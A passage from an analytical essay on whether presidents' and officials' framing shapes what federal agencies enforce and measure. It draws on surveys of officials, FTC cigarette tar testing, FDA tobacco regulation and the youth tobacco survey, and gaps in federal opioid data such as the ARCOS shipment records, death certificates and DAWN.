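Surveys avoid some of these problems by asking the people who set priorities. A 2014 survey of 14,698 senior federal officials, both political appointees and career staff, received 3,551 responses. It asked how much direct influence the White House and Congress each had over their agency's enforcement priorities, on a scale from 0 for "none" to 4 for "a great deal". Kiker and Lewis averaged the answers for each agency. The White House scored 1.48, about halfway between "little" and "some". Congress scored 1.78, so a change in enforcement shouldn't be attributed to the president without checking what Congress was doing.

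Agencies that handled one of President Obama's priorities reported more White House influence than other agencies did, at 2.20 compared with 1.33. After adjusting for agency structure, ideology and other factors, Kiker and Lewis put the difference at 0.71 points. The same agencies also reported more influence from Congress, by 0.34 points.

Kiker and Lewis's findings are limited evidence that agencies follow presidential speech, because they identified priorities only partly from Obama's 2014 State of the Union address. They also counted as a priority any agency with a highly visible failure during his presidency. The Veterans Health Administration, then in the middle of a hospital scandal, reported some of the strongest White House influence. The White House would surely have taken an interest in its hospitals whatever the speech had covered.

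An agency's structure mattered too. Cabinet departments averaged 1.71, while agencies outside both the cabinet and the president's own office averaged 0.97. Officials at most independent regulatory commissions, including the Consumer Product Safety Commission, reported having a lot of freedom to set priorities and little White House influence. They gave those answers 12 years before *Trump v. Slaughter* and might well answer differently now.

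The exact numbers should be treated with caution because three-quarters of the officials did not reply. The paper is also a conference draft, and its text and results table disagree about whether officials outside Washington feel more or less White House influence. The wording of the question is a bigger problem for studying framing. An official who drops a line of inquiry after hearing a speech may not consider that "direct influence", so the survey could miss the effect of framing.

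A 2020 survey that Bednar analyzed suggests how a president can change an independent commission's agenda while its staff see little sign of White House involvement. Among the 492 officials who worked on federal rules and answered the rulemaking questions, those in independent commissions ranked the president's influence over their agenda below that of career staff, Congress and the companies they regulated. Yet 60 percent of commission respondents said their agency's policy agenda had changed moderately or significantly after Trump's first inauguration, compared with 77 percent in executive agencies. The commission respondents gave the most credit to their own political appointees, and presidents choose the commissioners and often the chair. The response rate was only 9 percent, so the ranking is more informative than the percentages.

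### Orders that agencies carry out unevenly

Joshua Kennedy's "'Do This! Do That!' and Nothing Will Happen" (2015) found that agencies carried out executive orders unevenly. If agencies followed presidents closely, it should be clearest with formal orders like these, which leave less doubt about what the president wants.

President Clinton's 1994 order on environmental justice told agencies to consider in their new rules whether environmental harms fell unfairly on poor and minority communities. *Political control and policy making uncertainty in executive orders* examined nearly 2,000 final rules that cited the order and found that its use differed considerably between administrations. Part of the explanation is that officials were cautious because the subject is complicated and they were unsure what the order required. A speech usually gives officials even less guidance than an order does.

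Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had a similar problem with vague guidance. Kiker and Lewis recount that in 2011 the agency's director gave officers 19 factors to weigh before pursuing a deportation. Most were vague, all had equal weight, and front-line officers balked. The following year the administration set out specific criteria for people who had come to the country as children, such as arriving before age 16 and living in the United States for at least five years. Although Obama and the secretary of homeland security agreed on the policy, they had to spell it out because the people who made the daily decisions did not share their view.

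Even a willing agency may lack the staff to do what the president wants. This is one reason that agencies finished only 64 percent of the proposed rules in Bednar's study before the president's first term ended. Studies of speech and enforcement rarely account for staffing, so an agency with too few investigators may appear to have ignored a speech that its leaders took seriously.

Presidential pressure can also produce cases that fail in court. In 2025 the Trump administration created a military zone on the New Mexico border and directed prosecutors to charge migrants who crossed it with military trespass. Ceballos's *Presidential Administration Via Criminal Enforcement* describes how a federal magistrate judge dismissed those charges in dozens of cases because prosecutors had not alleged enough facts about what the defendants knew or intended. A study that counts charges would count each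 of these cases as successful presidential influence. Ceballos argues that the risk of bringing such cases grows when presidents issue binding directives instead of general priorities, because presidents know less about individual cases than prosecutors do.

### From counting cases to choosing data

Experiments could separate the effect of a president's wording from the effects of the money, orders and appointments that come with it. In "Biased Policy Professionals" (2019), Sheheryar Banuri, Stefan Dercon and Varun Gauri gave hypothetical decisions to staff of the World Bank and Britain's Department for International Development. Their choices depended partly on whether the same outcomes were described as gains or as losses. So wording can affect even experienced officials whose employers expect them to follow evidence. But the experiment tested only a narrow kind of framing, and no participant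 was responding to a superior. A closer test would be to give investigators identical files of complaints with different presidential statements attached, and compare which complaints they pursued.

In studies of drug, violent crime and civil rights enforcement, federal prosecutors bring or accept more cases of the kinds that presidents emphasize. How much of this comes from what presidents say is uncertain, because no study has cleanly separated the effect of speech from that of the appointments and orders around it. There is less reason to expect the same response from a regulator with few staff or one whose members the president could not easily remove.

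Much less is known about how presidents affect which harms agencies record. The studies of presidential speech count cases or charges, and the surveys cover enforcement and rules. Prato and Turner's *The institutional foundations of the power to persuade* comes closer, with a mathematical model in which a president shapes the information that reaches officials, sometimes openly and sometimes covertly. The model explains how this could happen, but the paper does not measure how often it does.

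This gap also weakens the case counts, which depend on how officials classify cases. After September 11, prosecutors raised the number of terrorism cases partly by recoding old ones, and a rise in drug or immigration cases could partly reflect the same relabeling. A researcher who found that prosecutors' records followed the president's speeches might be measuring changes in labels as well as in work.

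Researchers could do a better study with public records. Agencies publish dated notices when they ask OMB to approve a questionnaire. Researchers could use these to date when questions about a harm were added to federal forms or removed, then compare those dates with what presidents were saying, much as Whitford and Yates did with drug cases. The notices would not show which questions agencies considered but never proposed.

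## What did official statements about smoking lead agencies to measure?

Cigarettes are useful for comparing official statements with federal data because officials have described the danger in several ways since the 1960s, and agencies have kept records, with dates, of what they counted under each description.

### The 1964 report and the warning label

On January 11, 1964, the surgeon general, the federal government's chief spokesman on public health, released *Smoking and Health*, a report by a committee of outside doctors and scientists. According to PBS NewsHour, the committee consulted more than 7,000 articles and concluded that smoking was a cause of lung cancer in men and the most important cause of chronic bronchitis. The National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health* notes that the committee called for "appropriate remedial action" but did not propose any.

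The FTC proposed a warning label the same month the surgeon general's report came out. By the end of June it had adopted a rule that would require cigarette packs and advertisements to disclose the hazards of smoking, starting January 1, 1965. Ravech (1964), in *Trade Regulation*, credits the report with prompting the FTC to act. The surgeon general had no power over the FTC, so the agency seems to have responded to the report without being ordered to.

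The FTC brought cases against cigarette makers for decades. *Cigarette Advertising, Health Information and Regulation Before 1970* (Calfee, 1985) describes complaints from 1942 and 1943 against most of the major manufacturers, over advertisements that promised less irritation or coughing. The FTC did not regard cigarettes as dangerous at the time. In its 1950 decision against R.J. Reynolds, it found that moderate smoking by healthy people was "not appreciably harmful". This finding helped the FTC's case, because if all cigarettes were about equally harmless, a brand that claimed to be gentler than the others was deceiving people.

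Large studies linking smoking to lung cancer began to appear that year. In 1955 the FTC issued guides that discouraged health claims across the industry, and TIME's *New Rules for Cigarettes* connected the guides to the new research. So the FTC was interested in cigarettes and health long before the surgeon general's report.

The report led the FTC to object to what cigarette advertisements left out. Its earlier cases had challenged claims that manufacturers made, but for the 1964 rule it reasoned that advertising the pleasures of such a hazardous product without mentioning the hazard was deceptive. Ravech doubted that the legal precedents supported this, since cigarette advertisements promised enjoyment rather than health. This argument depended on an authoritative finding that cigarettes were dangerous, which the committee had just supplied. The FTC could also now make industry-wide rules,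 using a procedure it had created only in 1963 and first applied to sleeping bags, batteries and binoculars.

The scientific evidence probably mattered more than the official who announced it. Britain's Royal College of Physicians had reached similar conclusions in 1962 without prompting from Washington. The FTC's rule covered cigarettes but not pipes or cigars, which fit the evidence, since the surgeon general's committee had found little or no increase in death rates among most pipe and cigar smokers. The narrower rule might also suggest that the agency considered only the products the surgeon general had warned about.

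Congress then took over from the FTC. The tobacco industry preferred regulation by Congress because it expected lawmakers to protect it, the historian Sarah Milov told Friedman for History.com. In August 1964 the House Commerce Committee asked the FTC to postpone its rule, and the FTC agreed within days. The FTC had wanted packs to warn that smoking "may cause death from cancer and other diseases". The 1965 Act required only the words "may be hazardous to your health", according to the Cry Wolf Project's *Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965*. The Act also barred agencies from requiring any health statement in advertisements for cigarettes that carried the label.

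The Act did more for measurement than for warnings. It required yearly reports on cigarette advertising and on the health effects of smoking, so agencies had to keep collecting information after the publicity around the 1964 report faded. Because the requirement was in a statute, a later surgeon general or president could not end it by turning to other issues.

### What the smoking machine counted

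In 1966 the Public Health Service, the surgeon general's agency, said that cigarettes with less tar and nicotine were probably less harmful. The FTC had persuaded manufacturers to stop advertising tar figures in 1960, but it now told them they could publish the figures if they used a standard test and made no health claims. The FTC opened its own laboratory in 1967 and began reporting test results to Congress, according to *Cigarette Testing and the Federal Trade Commission*, a history by FTC staff member Peeler.

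The laboratory's machine took a two-second, 35-milliliter puff from each cigarette once a minute until a butt of fixed length remained. A glass-fiber pad called a Cambridge filter caught the particles in the smoke. Technicians weighed the particles, subtracted the water and nicotine, and recorded the rest as tar.

People smoke differently from the testing machine because they want nicotine. A smoker who switches to a weaker cigarette tends to inhale more deeply, puff more often or smoke more cigarettes to get a similar dose of nicotine, and takes in more tar along with it. Researchers call this compensation. Manufacturers could also lower a cigarette's rating by putting tiny ventilation holes around the filter. The machine drew in air through the holes, which diluted the smoke, but smokers often covered them with their lips or fingers. Faster-burning paper also lowered the rating because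 the machine took fewer puffs from each cigarette.

In studies that Calfee reviewed, blocking the ventilation holes in cigarette filters raised tar and nicotine yields by 59 to 293 percent. Another study found that nicotine ratings differed as much as sevenfold between brands, but the amount of nicotine smokers took in differed by only 30 to 40 percent. A smoker who trusted the ratings would have expected to take in about 86 percent less nicotine after switching from the brand with the highest rating to the one with the lowest.

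Manufacturers marketed low-rated brands as "light" or "low tar", and some advertised the exact numbers. American Tobacco told smokers that they would get less tar from ten packs of Carlton than from one pack of certain other brands. This matched the FTC's ratings, which were 1 milligram per cigarette for Carlton and more than 10 for the other brands. But people don't smoke the way the FTC's testing machine did, so smokers couldn't rely on the comparison. The FTC settled charges over the claim in 1995. Brown & Williamson's Barclay brand also had a 1-milligram rating, because its air channels stayed open in the machine. Competitors said that smokers' lips crushed the channels. After they complained, the FTC revoked the rating and estimated the true figure at 3 to 7 milligrams.

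The FTC acknowledged from the start, in 1967, that "no two human smokers smoke in the same way." It said it wanted the test to provide a standard comparison between brands, not an estimate of what anyone inhaled, and the test did that reasonably well. But the FTC also justified publishing the numbers as information about risk, and Senator Warren Magnuson, who had asked for the reports, hoped they would encourage smokers to switch. The American Heart Association later told the FTC that its testing and reporting encouraged people to believe low-tar cigarettes were safer.

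The FTC's years of past results became a reason to keep its test unchanged. In 1977 the manufacturer Lorillard asked it to insert some cigarettes less deeply, so that the machine's holder would not cover their ventilation holes. The FTC refused, partly because nobody had shown that the new depth would match how people smoked, and partly because a change would break continuity with earlier results. In 1983 it asked for comments on compensation. Health charities called for research into what smokers actually inhaled, while Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds and American Brands argued that compensation was irrelevant to the test. The FTC did not change the method. It closed its laboratory in 1987, mainly to save money, and the industry's own laboratory took over most of the testing.

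In 1994 the FTC asked the National Cancer Institute to organize a review of the test. The reviewers recommended giving consumers information that better reflected what smokers get from their cigarettes, as FTC (1996) reported to Congress. In 2001 the institute found no convincing evidence that the changes in cigarette design had benefited public health. The FTC voted 4-0 in November 2008 to withdraw its support for the test because its reasons for allowing the claims in 1966 no longer held.

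For more than 40 years, the federal government encouraged or published precise figures that gave smokers little information about their own exposure. The Public Health Service's statement may well explain why the FTC changed course in 1966, though health groups and senators were pressing for the same change. It does not explain the choice to measure tar, since *Consumer Reports* had published tar and nicotine figures in the early 1950s and a British industry body began doing so in 1965. Scientists, magazines and regulators all believed that less tar meant less harm, which was reasonable at the time.

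The FTC did neglect other hazards in the smoke. It added carbon monoxide to the test only in 1980, and it later noted that smoke contains thousands of compounds but that smokers had ready access to figures for only three (FTC 1999). The main error, though, was relying on a machine that always puffs in the same way, when people don't. More testing of the same kind would not have exposed this error, which researchers found by studying smokers.

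Calfee argues that the FTC made things worse by restricting tar advertising before 1966. He points out that average tar and nicotine content fell by more than a third between 1957 and 1960, when companies competed openly on those figures, and fell more slowly afterwards. His account is useful evidence against the assumption that companies will never advertise the dangers of their own products. But he relies heavily on measured yields to show that cigarettes improved, so compensation weakens his argument as well as the FTC's.

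### From habit to addiction

The 1964 report treated smoking as a habit and reserved the word "addiction" for drugs such as heroin. In 1988 Surgeon General C. Everett Koop released *The Health Consequences of Smoking: Nicotine Addiction*. It concluded that nicotine makes cigarettes addictive, through processes similar to those in heroin and cocaine addiction.

The change mattered to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) because the legal definition of a drug includes products "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". Describing smoking as a pleasant habit gives the FDA little reason to think cigarettes meet this definition. If nicotine is addictive, it matters whether manufacturers intend that effect. An investigator would then want to see a company's internal research and how it controls the nicotine in its products, neither of which the FTC's machine could show.

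The FDA began its investigation six years after Koop's report. In 1977 it had refused a petition to regulate cigarettes as drugs, and it changed its position only after David Kessler became commissioner in 1990. In February 1994 Kessler wrote to a coalition of health groups that the FDA was reconsidering. His investigators learned that Brown & Williamson had developed a tobacco plant called Y-1 with about twice the usual amount of nicotine. The FTC, which had published nicotine yields since 1967, treated nicotine as something for smokers to avoid, while the FDA treated it as a dose that a company could choose.

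In a finding published in the Federal Register in 1996, the FDA argued that cigarettes deliver pharmacologically active doses of nicotine and that companies could foresee people smoking to get those doses. It also defended its definition of addiction and the claim that experts agreed nicotine was addictive. Koop's report had helped establish the consensus on which the agency's legal case depended, though it had not forced the FDA to act.

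The FDA's rule focused on children, even though most addicted smokers were adults. Kessler called nicotine addiction a "pediatric disease" because most smokers start as teenagers. The proposal, published in the Federal Register (1995), cited estimates that more than 3 million American adolescents smoked and another million boys used smokeless tobacco. The final rule barred sales to anyone under 18, banned free samples and restricted most advertising to black-and-white text, according to FindLaw. The FDA planned to judge the rule's success by how far teenage tobacco use fell within seven years, so the number of young users mattered more than the number of adults who quit.

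Cigars and pipe tobacco also contain nicotine, but the FDA left them out, saying it lacked enough evidence about them. That may be partly because its investigators had concentrated on cigarette and smokeless-tobacco companies. But the FDA was not the only body to change direction. Mississippi's attorney general sued tobacco companies in May 1994 to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. As a state official, he did not answer to the president and was unlikely to be following Kessler's lead, and leaked company documents were giving both of them new evidence that year.

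The Supreme Court struck down the FDA's rule in March 2000 by five votes to four. The majority accepted that tobacco was perhaps the greatest single threat to public health in the country, but held that Congress had not given the FDA power over tobacco, citing the series of tobacco laws that began with the 1965 Act. The FDA had answered a similar objection in 1996 by arguing that accepting it would rule out almost any restriction on tobacco. Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco in the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009, 21 years after Koop's report.

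### Youth vaping

The new authority created a need for regular data on teenagers. The National Youth Tobacco Survey, a questionnaire for students in grades 6 to 12, had run sporadically since 1999. From 2012, the FDA and the CDC ran it every year, according to the FDA's *National Youth Tobacco Survey (NYTS)*.

The National Youth Tobacco Survey found that the share of high-school students who had used an e-cigarette in the past month rose from 11.7 percent in 2017 to 20.8 percent in 2018. After seeing early results, FDA Commissioner Scott Gottlieb called youth vaping an epidemic in September 2018, and Surgeon General Jerome Adams did the same in an advisory that December. FDA's *National Youth Tobacco Survey, 2024*, a later filing to the White House budget office, confirms that the advisory was based on the survey. In this case, the officials were following the data. Publicity could not have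 inflated the figures the way it can inflate a count of complaints, because the survey questions a sample of students whether or not anyone has complained.

Some investigations began before Gottlieb's statement. The FDA demanded documents from Juul, the leading e-cigarette company, in April 2018, and the Massachusetts attorney general announced an investigation of it in July. Soon after the statement, the FDA inspected Juul's headquarters unannounced. In October 2019 the FTC sent 6(b) orders about sales and marketing to six e-cigarette companies. Its earlier plan to send orders to 15 had been delayed because it needed White House approval, which six orders did not. The word "epidemic" may have added urgency, but the surge in use better explains why federal and state investigators turned to the same company.

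The survey also covered more than the officials had warned about. By 2025 it included 12 types of tobacco product, so it could detect trends that nobody had declared an emergency. In 2024 it found that nicotine pouches had become the second most common product among students. But it doesn't measure how many adults gave up cigarettes by switching to e-cigarettes. An official who relied only on the student survey would miss that possible benefit, which the FDA has to weigh against the risk to teenagers when it decides whether to authorize a product.

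### The 2025 staff cuts

The health department's layoffs of April 1, 2025, eliminated the CDC's Office on Smoking and Health, which had helped run the National Youth Tobacco Survey. That year's data collection ran from January 6 to April 4. FDA's methodology report, *2025 National Youth Tobacco Survey* (2025), states that collection stopped earlier than planned and reached 196 schools instead of the intended 250.

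The cuts explain only some of the survey's problems. The share of selected schools that took part had already fallen from 76.8 percent in 2018 to 42.7 percent in 2024, and it fell to 36 percent in 2025. Even so, 23,630 students answered, enough for a fairly precise national estimate. *E-Cigarette and Nicotine Pouch Use Among Youth, United States, 2025* (Seaman Jones, Cordova, Hoffmeyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that 5.2 percent of students had vaped in the past month, with a margin of error from 4.7 to 5.9 percent. The 2024 figure was 5.9 percent, so the apparent improvement might be sampling error. The margin of error also doesn't account for the possibility that schools that declined to take part had different vaping rates from those that agreed.

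The government also took much longer to publish its findings. In earlier years, it had published them before releasing the data. On March 4, 2026, the FDA released the 2025 data with no analysis (Glantz, 2026, *FDA releases 2025 NYTS data without any analysis*). The tobacco company Altria and researchers at Rutgers University each published a summary the next day. The FDA's own findings followed in mid-2026, more than a year after the last students had answered the survey. The study by Seaman Jones and colleagues, which reported that 64 percent of students who vaped used the Geek Bar brand, came out in October. An agency that wants to act against a particular product needs brand-level data while the product is still popular.

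Adult smoking data were affected too. STAT News' *Smoking rates are at a historic low* (2026) reports that smoking among American adults fell below 10 percent in 2024 for the first time on record, but the public learned this in March 2026 from an outside researcher's analysis of government data. States could not easily fill the gap. Many run their own youth tobacco surveys, but they waited nearly five months in 2025 for federal tobacco-control money, according to the American Lung Association's *Federal Highlights*.

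Framing is an unlikely cause of the layoffs at the CDC's smoking office, since the same layoffs left CDC programs on Alzheimer's disease, epilepsy and rape prevention without staff, according to ABC News' *CDC's new director is pressed to do something about its zombie programs* (2026). Congress had given the smoking office $246 million for 2026, but its staff were still cut off from their work that August. The FDA rehired most of its tobacco staff and took over the youth survey.

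FDA reported in its *Change Request for OMB Control No. 0910-0932* (2025) that it revised the survey's 2026 questionnaire to comply with Executive Order 14168, which forbids federal forms to ask about gender identity. Although the order was not about tobacco, it limits what the survey can show about smoking and vaping among transgender students.

By mid-2026 the FDA was collecting that year's data and had asked for comments on surveys for 2027 to 2029. A bipartisan group of state Attorneys General (2026) urged the FDA to continue and supported its plan for a larger sample. The CDC's smoking office had not recovered in the same way. In October 2026 CDC leaders told employees that a hiring plan was almost finished, but employees had been hearing similar messages since March, according to *CDC hiring plan and more permanent leadership coming soon, director tells staff* (Heckman, 2026).

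## Why did official data trail the opioid crisis?

Opioids such as oxycodone, heroin and fentanyl are harder to track than cigarettes because different bodies keep records on the doctors, pharmacies, dealers, emergency rooms and coroners involved. Opioid overdoses killed nearly 3 in every 100,000 Americans in 2000 and 15 in 2017, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration’s Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019). Officials first talked mainly about patients with untreated pain, then about misuse and crime, and by 2017 about a public-health emergency. In 2025 President Trump declared fentanyl a weapon of mass destruction.

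### Untreated pain

On December 12, 1995, the FDA approved OxyContin, Purdue Pharma's slow-release form of oxycodone. One tablet could relieve pain for up to 12 hours. The label included a claim that delayed absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug".

Two clinical trials supported OxyContin's use for pain, but the label's claim about abuse had much weaker support. In testimony published by Marketplace (2017), a lawyer suggested to Robert Reder, who had handled the label for Purdue, that this claim had replaced a statement that nobody had studied the question. Reder recalled that the FDA had made the change on its own and that he never asked why, though Purdue had an obvious interest in that account.

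In 2002, John Jenkins, who directed the FDA's Office of New Drugs, told a Senate committee that the agency had expected less abuse because a tablet that released oxycodone slowly would not produce a sudden high. The FDA had also relied on the record of MS Contin, Purdue's slow-release morphine, which had been sold for years without significant reports of abuse. The FDA knew that crushing and injecting a tablet could kill, and the label warned against it, but the agency didn't expect many people to try.

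The older drug MS Contin's record was a poor guide to OxyContin for the FDA, because Purdue had marketed MS Contin to cancer patients and OxyContin largely for chronic pain. OxyContin prescriptions for pain unrelated to cancer rose from about 670,000 in 1997 to 6.2 million in 2002. Many more people therefore had the tablets at home than the FDA could have expected from MS Contin's record.

The concern about pain was genuine. In January 2002 the FDA's outside advisers warned that restrictions could hurt legitimate patients and undo progress in treating them. But when untreated pain is seen as the problem, a rise in prescriptions looks like success. The DEA sets a yearly limit on oxycodone production based on estimates of medical and other legitimate needs, and the 2013 limit was more than four times the 2002 limit. Jenkins described no effort to count the patients who became addicted while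 taking OxyContin as directed.

### Misuse and crime

By 2001, reports of abuse had led officials to describe OxyContin as a valuable drug that some people were misusing. That July, Purdue and the FDA added a boxed warning, the strongest kind. The new label, *OxyContin CII (Oxycodone HCl Controlled-Release) Tablets*, listed the drug's potential for abuse as similar to morphine's.

The DEA began its first plan aimed at a single brand of drug that spring. Its investigators looked for theft, fraudulent prescriptions, overprescribing and "doctor shopping", which means visiting one doctor after another until one prescribes the drug. The DEA calls all this diversion, the movement of a legal drug into the illegal market. That category doesn't include patients who become dependent on a lawful prescription and never sell the drug.

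In April 2011 the Office of National Drug Control Policy (ONDCP), the White House drug office, released a plan titled *Epidemic*. The office's director, Gil Kerlikowske, said the country was "in the midst of a public health crisis" (Fiore and Walker, 2011, *White House Targets Painkiller Abuse*). The office had changed its language more than its measurements. The plan's goal was to cut prescription drug abuse by 15 percent within five years (ONDCP, 2011).

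The federal survey of drug use did provide evidence against the idea that criminals were the main suppliers. According to figures for 2009 from the Office of Justice Programs, 70 percent of people who had used painkillers without a prescription of their own got them from a friend or relative, and only about 5 percent got them from a dealer or other stranger. This gave the White House a good reason to include the disposal of leftover pills in its plan. But the figures did not cover people who were dependent on their own prescriptions.

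A target that covers only prescription drugs can also be met if people switch to heroin. Heroin deaths began rising sharply around 2010. The FDA (2013) found that a new OxyContin tablet was harder to abuse by injection. A presidential commission later noted the hypothesis that the change to this tablet, along with scarcer and more expensive pills, had contributed to the rise in heroin and illegal synthetic opioids. The change made OxyContin safer but may have shifted some of the harm to other drugs.

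### The pill records

The DEA already held a detailed record of where the pills went. Manufacturers and distributors must report their shipments of oxycodone and similar drugs to its ARCOS database, including the buyer, seller, date and number of doses. Investigators could use it to find small-town pharmacies ordering far more pills than their customers were likely to need.

The public could not see these transaction records. The DEA said they were crucial to law enforcement, and drug companies said they contained confidential business information. About 1,300 local governments and tribes that were suing the companies subpoenaed the data. The federal judge in charge, Dan Polster, ordered the DEA to hand it over, reasoning that it consisted of the companies' business records and was more than three years old. With the data, the plaintiffs found companies they had not known to sue and dropped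 others they had named by mistake.

But when The Washington Post and the publisher of a West Virginia newspaper asked counties for copies of the records, Polster accepted the arguments for secrecy. In June 2019 the Sixth Circuit ruled that he had abused his discretion (*In re National Prescription Opiate Litigation*). The following month he made the records through the end of 2012 public.

The Washington Post (2019) analyzed shipments of oxycodone and hydrocodone, the two most common opioid pills, from 2006 to 2012. KFF Health News' *America Was Saturated With 76 Billion Pain Pills For Half A Decade* (2019) reports that the shipments totaled 76 billion pills and that six companies distributed 75 percent of them.

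The focus on crime probably helped keep the records closed, because it made shipment data look like evidence for investigators rather than health statistics. But the companies would have wanted secrecy however the problem was described, and secrecy can't explain why the DEA was slow to act on data it already had.

The inspector general found more ordinary faults in the DEA's data collection. Some companies reported only quarterly, so the DEA often waited a full year for complete figures. Federal rules also required companies to report suspicious orders, and in 2008 the DEA built a database for those reports. It contained reports from only 8 of about 1,400 manufacturers and distributors. Most of the others had sent theirs to DEA field offices, which never uploaded them. When the inspector general asked for those reports, the DEA could not find them.

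### Deaths with no drug named

Coroners and medical examiners can list the drugs involved when they certify an overdose death, but in 2012 about a quarter of these certificates named no specific drug. Those deaths counted toward the national total for overdoses but not the total for opioids.

Ruhm (2016), in *Drug poisoning deaths in the United States, 1999–2012*, estimated what the certificates would have shown if each had named at least one drug. He first calculated, for every county, the share of drug deaths with a named drug. He then estimated how the chance that a certificate mentioned a prescription opioid depended on that share, after adjusting for characteristics such as age, sex, race, education and region. The model was a probit, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes:

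Probability of an opioid mention = Φ(α + βS + γX)

S is the county's share of deaths with a named drug, and X is the other characteristics. Ruhm estimated α, β and γ from the data, and Φ converts the sum into a probability. He then set S to 1 for every death, as if all counties always named a drug, and averaged the resulting probabilities. By this estimate, prescription opioids were involved in 54.3 percent of the 41,502 drug deaths in 2012, or 22,534. The death certificates had named them in 38.6 percent, or 16,007.

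| Type of drug, 2012 | Deaths on certificates | Ruhm's estimate | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription opioids | 16,007 | 22,534 | 41% |
| Other narcotics, such as heroin and cocaine | 11,567 | 15,933 | 38% |
| Sedatives | 7,754 | 12,457 | 61% |
| Psychotropic drugs, such as antidepressants | 7,467 | 10,798 | 45% |

Ruhm's correction cut the share of deaths without a named drug from 24.2 percent to 3.7 percent. It could still mislead if people in counties with better death certificates take different drugs from people elsewhere for reasons the model doesn't account for. Examiners can also mistake heroin for morphine, because the body turns heroin into morphine.

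Official framing is a poor explanation for these gaps. Coroners and medical examiners don't answer to the White House, and their certificates undercounted sedatives even more than opioids. Ruhm points instead to differences in death certification. Certificates were more likely to omit the drug where coroners completed them instead of medical examiners, and in states without a chief medical examiner to oversee the work.

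The uncorrected national trend showed an emergency even though some death certificates did not name the drugs involved. Recorded deaths involving prescription opioids almost quadrupled between 1999 and 2012, and Ruhm's figure, which corrects for the missing names, rose only slightly faster.

The omissions distorted comparisons between states more. In 2014, Pennsylvania's opioid death rate was 8.5 per 100,000 based on death certificates, but 17.8 after Ruhm's correction. That moved the state from 32nd in the country to seventh, according to the Batten School's *Batten's Ruhm*, a summary of his later study. A federal program that sent money to the states with the highest reported rates could easily have passed over Pennsylvania.

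Later research using different methods also found a large undercount. A University of Rochester team estimated that unclassified overdoses between 1999 and 2016 included 99,160 additional opioid deaths (Medical Xpress, 2020). *What Your Death Certificate Says About You May Be Wrong* (Peppin, Coleman and colleagues, 2021) explains that even when the drug is named, the international coding system combines most opioids into two groups. This blurs the difference between fentanyl from a pharmacy and from an illegal laboratory, which call for very different investigations.

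### Industry and divided authority

Drug companies had the motive and the means to delay a response. In May 2000 the FDA objected to an OxyContin advertisement in a leading medical journal that implied doctors could use the drug as a first treatment for osteoarthritis. The FDA generally reviewed such advertisements only after publication. In 2007 Purdue and three executives pleaded guilty to misbranding and were fined $634 million. The UCSF Industry Documents Library's *Washington Post Opioid Collection* includes distributors' communications about ways to evade monitoring of suspicious orders.

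Industry influence and official framing are hard to separate, because an official can repeat a company's view of a drug without pressure from the company. The FDA believed OxyContin would attract less abuse partly because of its experience with another Purdue product.

Authority over opioids was also split between federal agencies and the states. The FDA approved the drugs and the DEA limited their production. States licensed doctors and kept prescription databases, which the DEA could use freely in some states and barely at all in others. Mandatory scheduled inspections left DEA field offices little time to pursue companies they suspected. The agency also stopped using a database of medical examiners' reports in 2007, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Drug Enforcement Administration allowed huge growth in painkiller supply* (2019). The inspector general concluded that the DEA had "failed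 to develop a comprehensive national strategy", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Justice Department slams DEA for allowing dramatic oxycodone production increase* (2019).

These problems probably explain more of the delay than official language does. Federal officials were openly alarmed about OxyContin by 2001, and in 2002 the DEA allowed less oxycodone than Purdue wanted. It then raised the national oxycodone limit for years while deaths increased. Presidential speeches may have led prosecutors to bring more drug cases, as Whitford and Yates found, but that would not have made the DEA's suspicious-order reports easier to find.

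Framing mattered most at the beginning. The FDA treated slow release as a safeguard before anyone had shown it was one, and the focus on pain gave officials little reason to check what happened to patients after they received a prescription.

### The 2017 emergency and DAWN

In July 2017 a commission appointed by President Trump urged him to declare an emergency, calling this its "first and most urgent recommendation", according to PBS's *Trump needs to declare national emergency for opioid crisis, commission says* (2017). The White House declared a public health emergency that October. Opioids killed 47,600 people that year, so officials were responding to a well-documented harm. The DEA sets production limits by calendar year, so it had probably already decided on its first large cut to oxycodone production, 25 percent for 2017.

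The emergency did bring more attention to data. In November the commission recommended reviving the Drug Abuse Warning Network (DAWN), which a White House office and the DEA had started in 1972 to track drug-related emergency room visits. DAWN staff read patients' records and noted the exact drug, including brand names and slang, whereas most other hospital systems relied on broad diagnostic codes. DAWN data showed that emergency visits for oxycodone overdoses more than doubled between 1998 and 2000.

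The Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), the health department agency that ran DAWN, had ended it in 2011. SAMHSA expected a new hospital survey to cost less and get a better response, according to its page *About Emergency Department Data*. The White House had called prescription drug abuse an epidemic earlier that year, but that framing did not keep DAWN running.

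SAMHSA ended DAWN before its replacement worked, and so lost a source of early warnings just before fentanyl deaths surged. Concern about DAWN's quality was reasonable. Outside the large cities where DAWN recruited extra hospitals, only 20 to 30 percent of selected hospitals took part, as SAMHSA acknowledges in *Drug Abuse Warning Network (DAWN), 2011*. But nationally representative data from the replacement survey were still not available when SAMHSA wrote *Drug and Alcohol Warning Network (DAWN)* (2024), a filing to the White House budget office.

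SAMHSA restarted DAWN in 2018 and, in a 2024 filing, credited the health department's 2017 opioid strategy. However, Congress had authorized the revival in December 2016, ten months before the emergency declaration, according to SAMHSA (2025). The declaration may have helped the project along, but the idea predated it.

The new system was still small. Its 2024 estimates came from 60 hospitals, and SAMHSA advised caution in comparing them with the previous year's. The agency stopped collecting data on June 13, 2025. SAMHSA's *Drug Abuse Warning Network (DAWN)* (2025) describes this as part of an effort to align the agency's work with "agency and administration priorities" and does not mention cost or quality.

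This makes a political decision the most likely explanation, but that decision was not necessarily about how to describe opioids. WBHM's *They've tracked Americans' drug use for decades* reports that the administration was also cutting health staff in general and had fired the team behind the national drug-use survey. More than half of SAMHSA's employees had left by May 2026, according to reports cited by Government Executive (2026). An agency losing that many people might have dropped DAWN regardless of the president's views on fentanyl.

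### Fentanyl as a weapon

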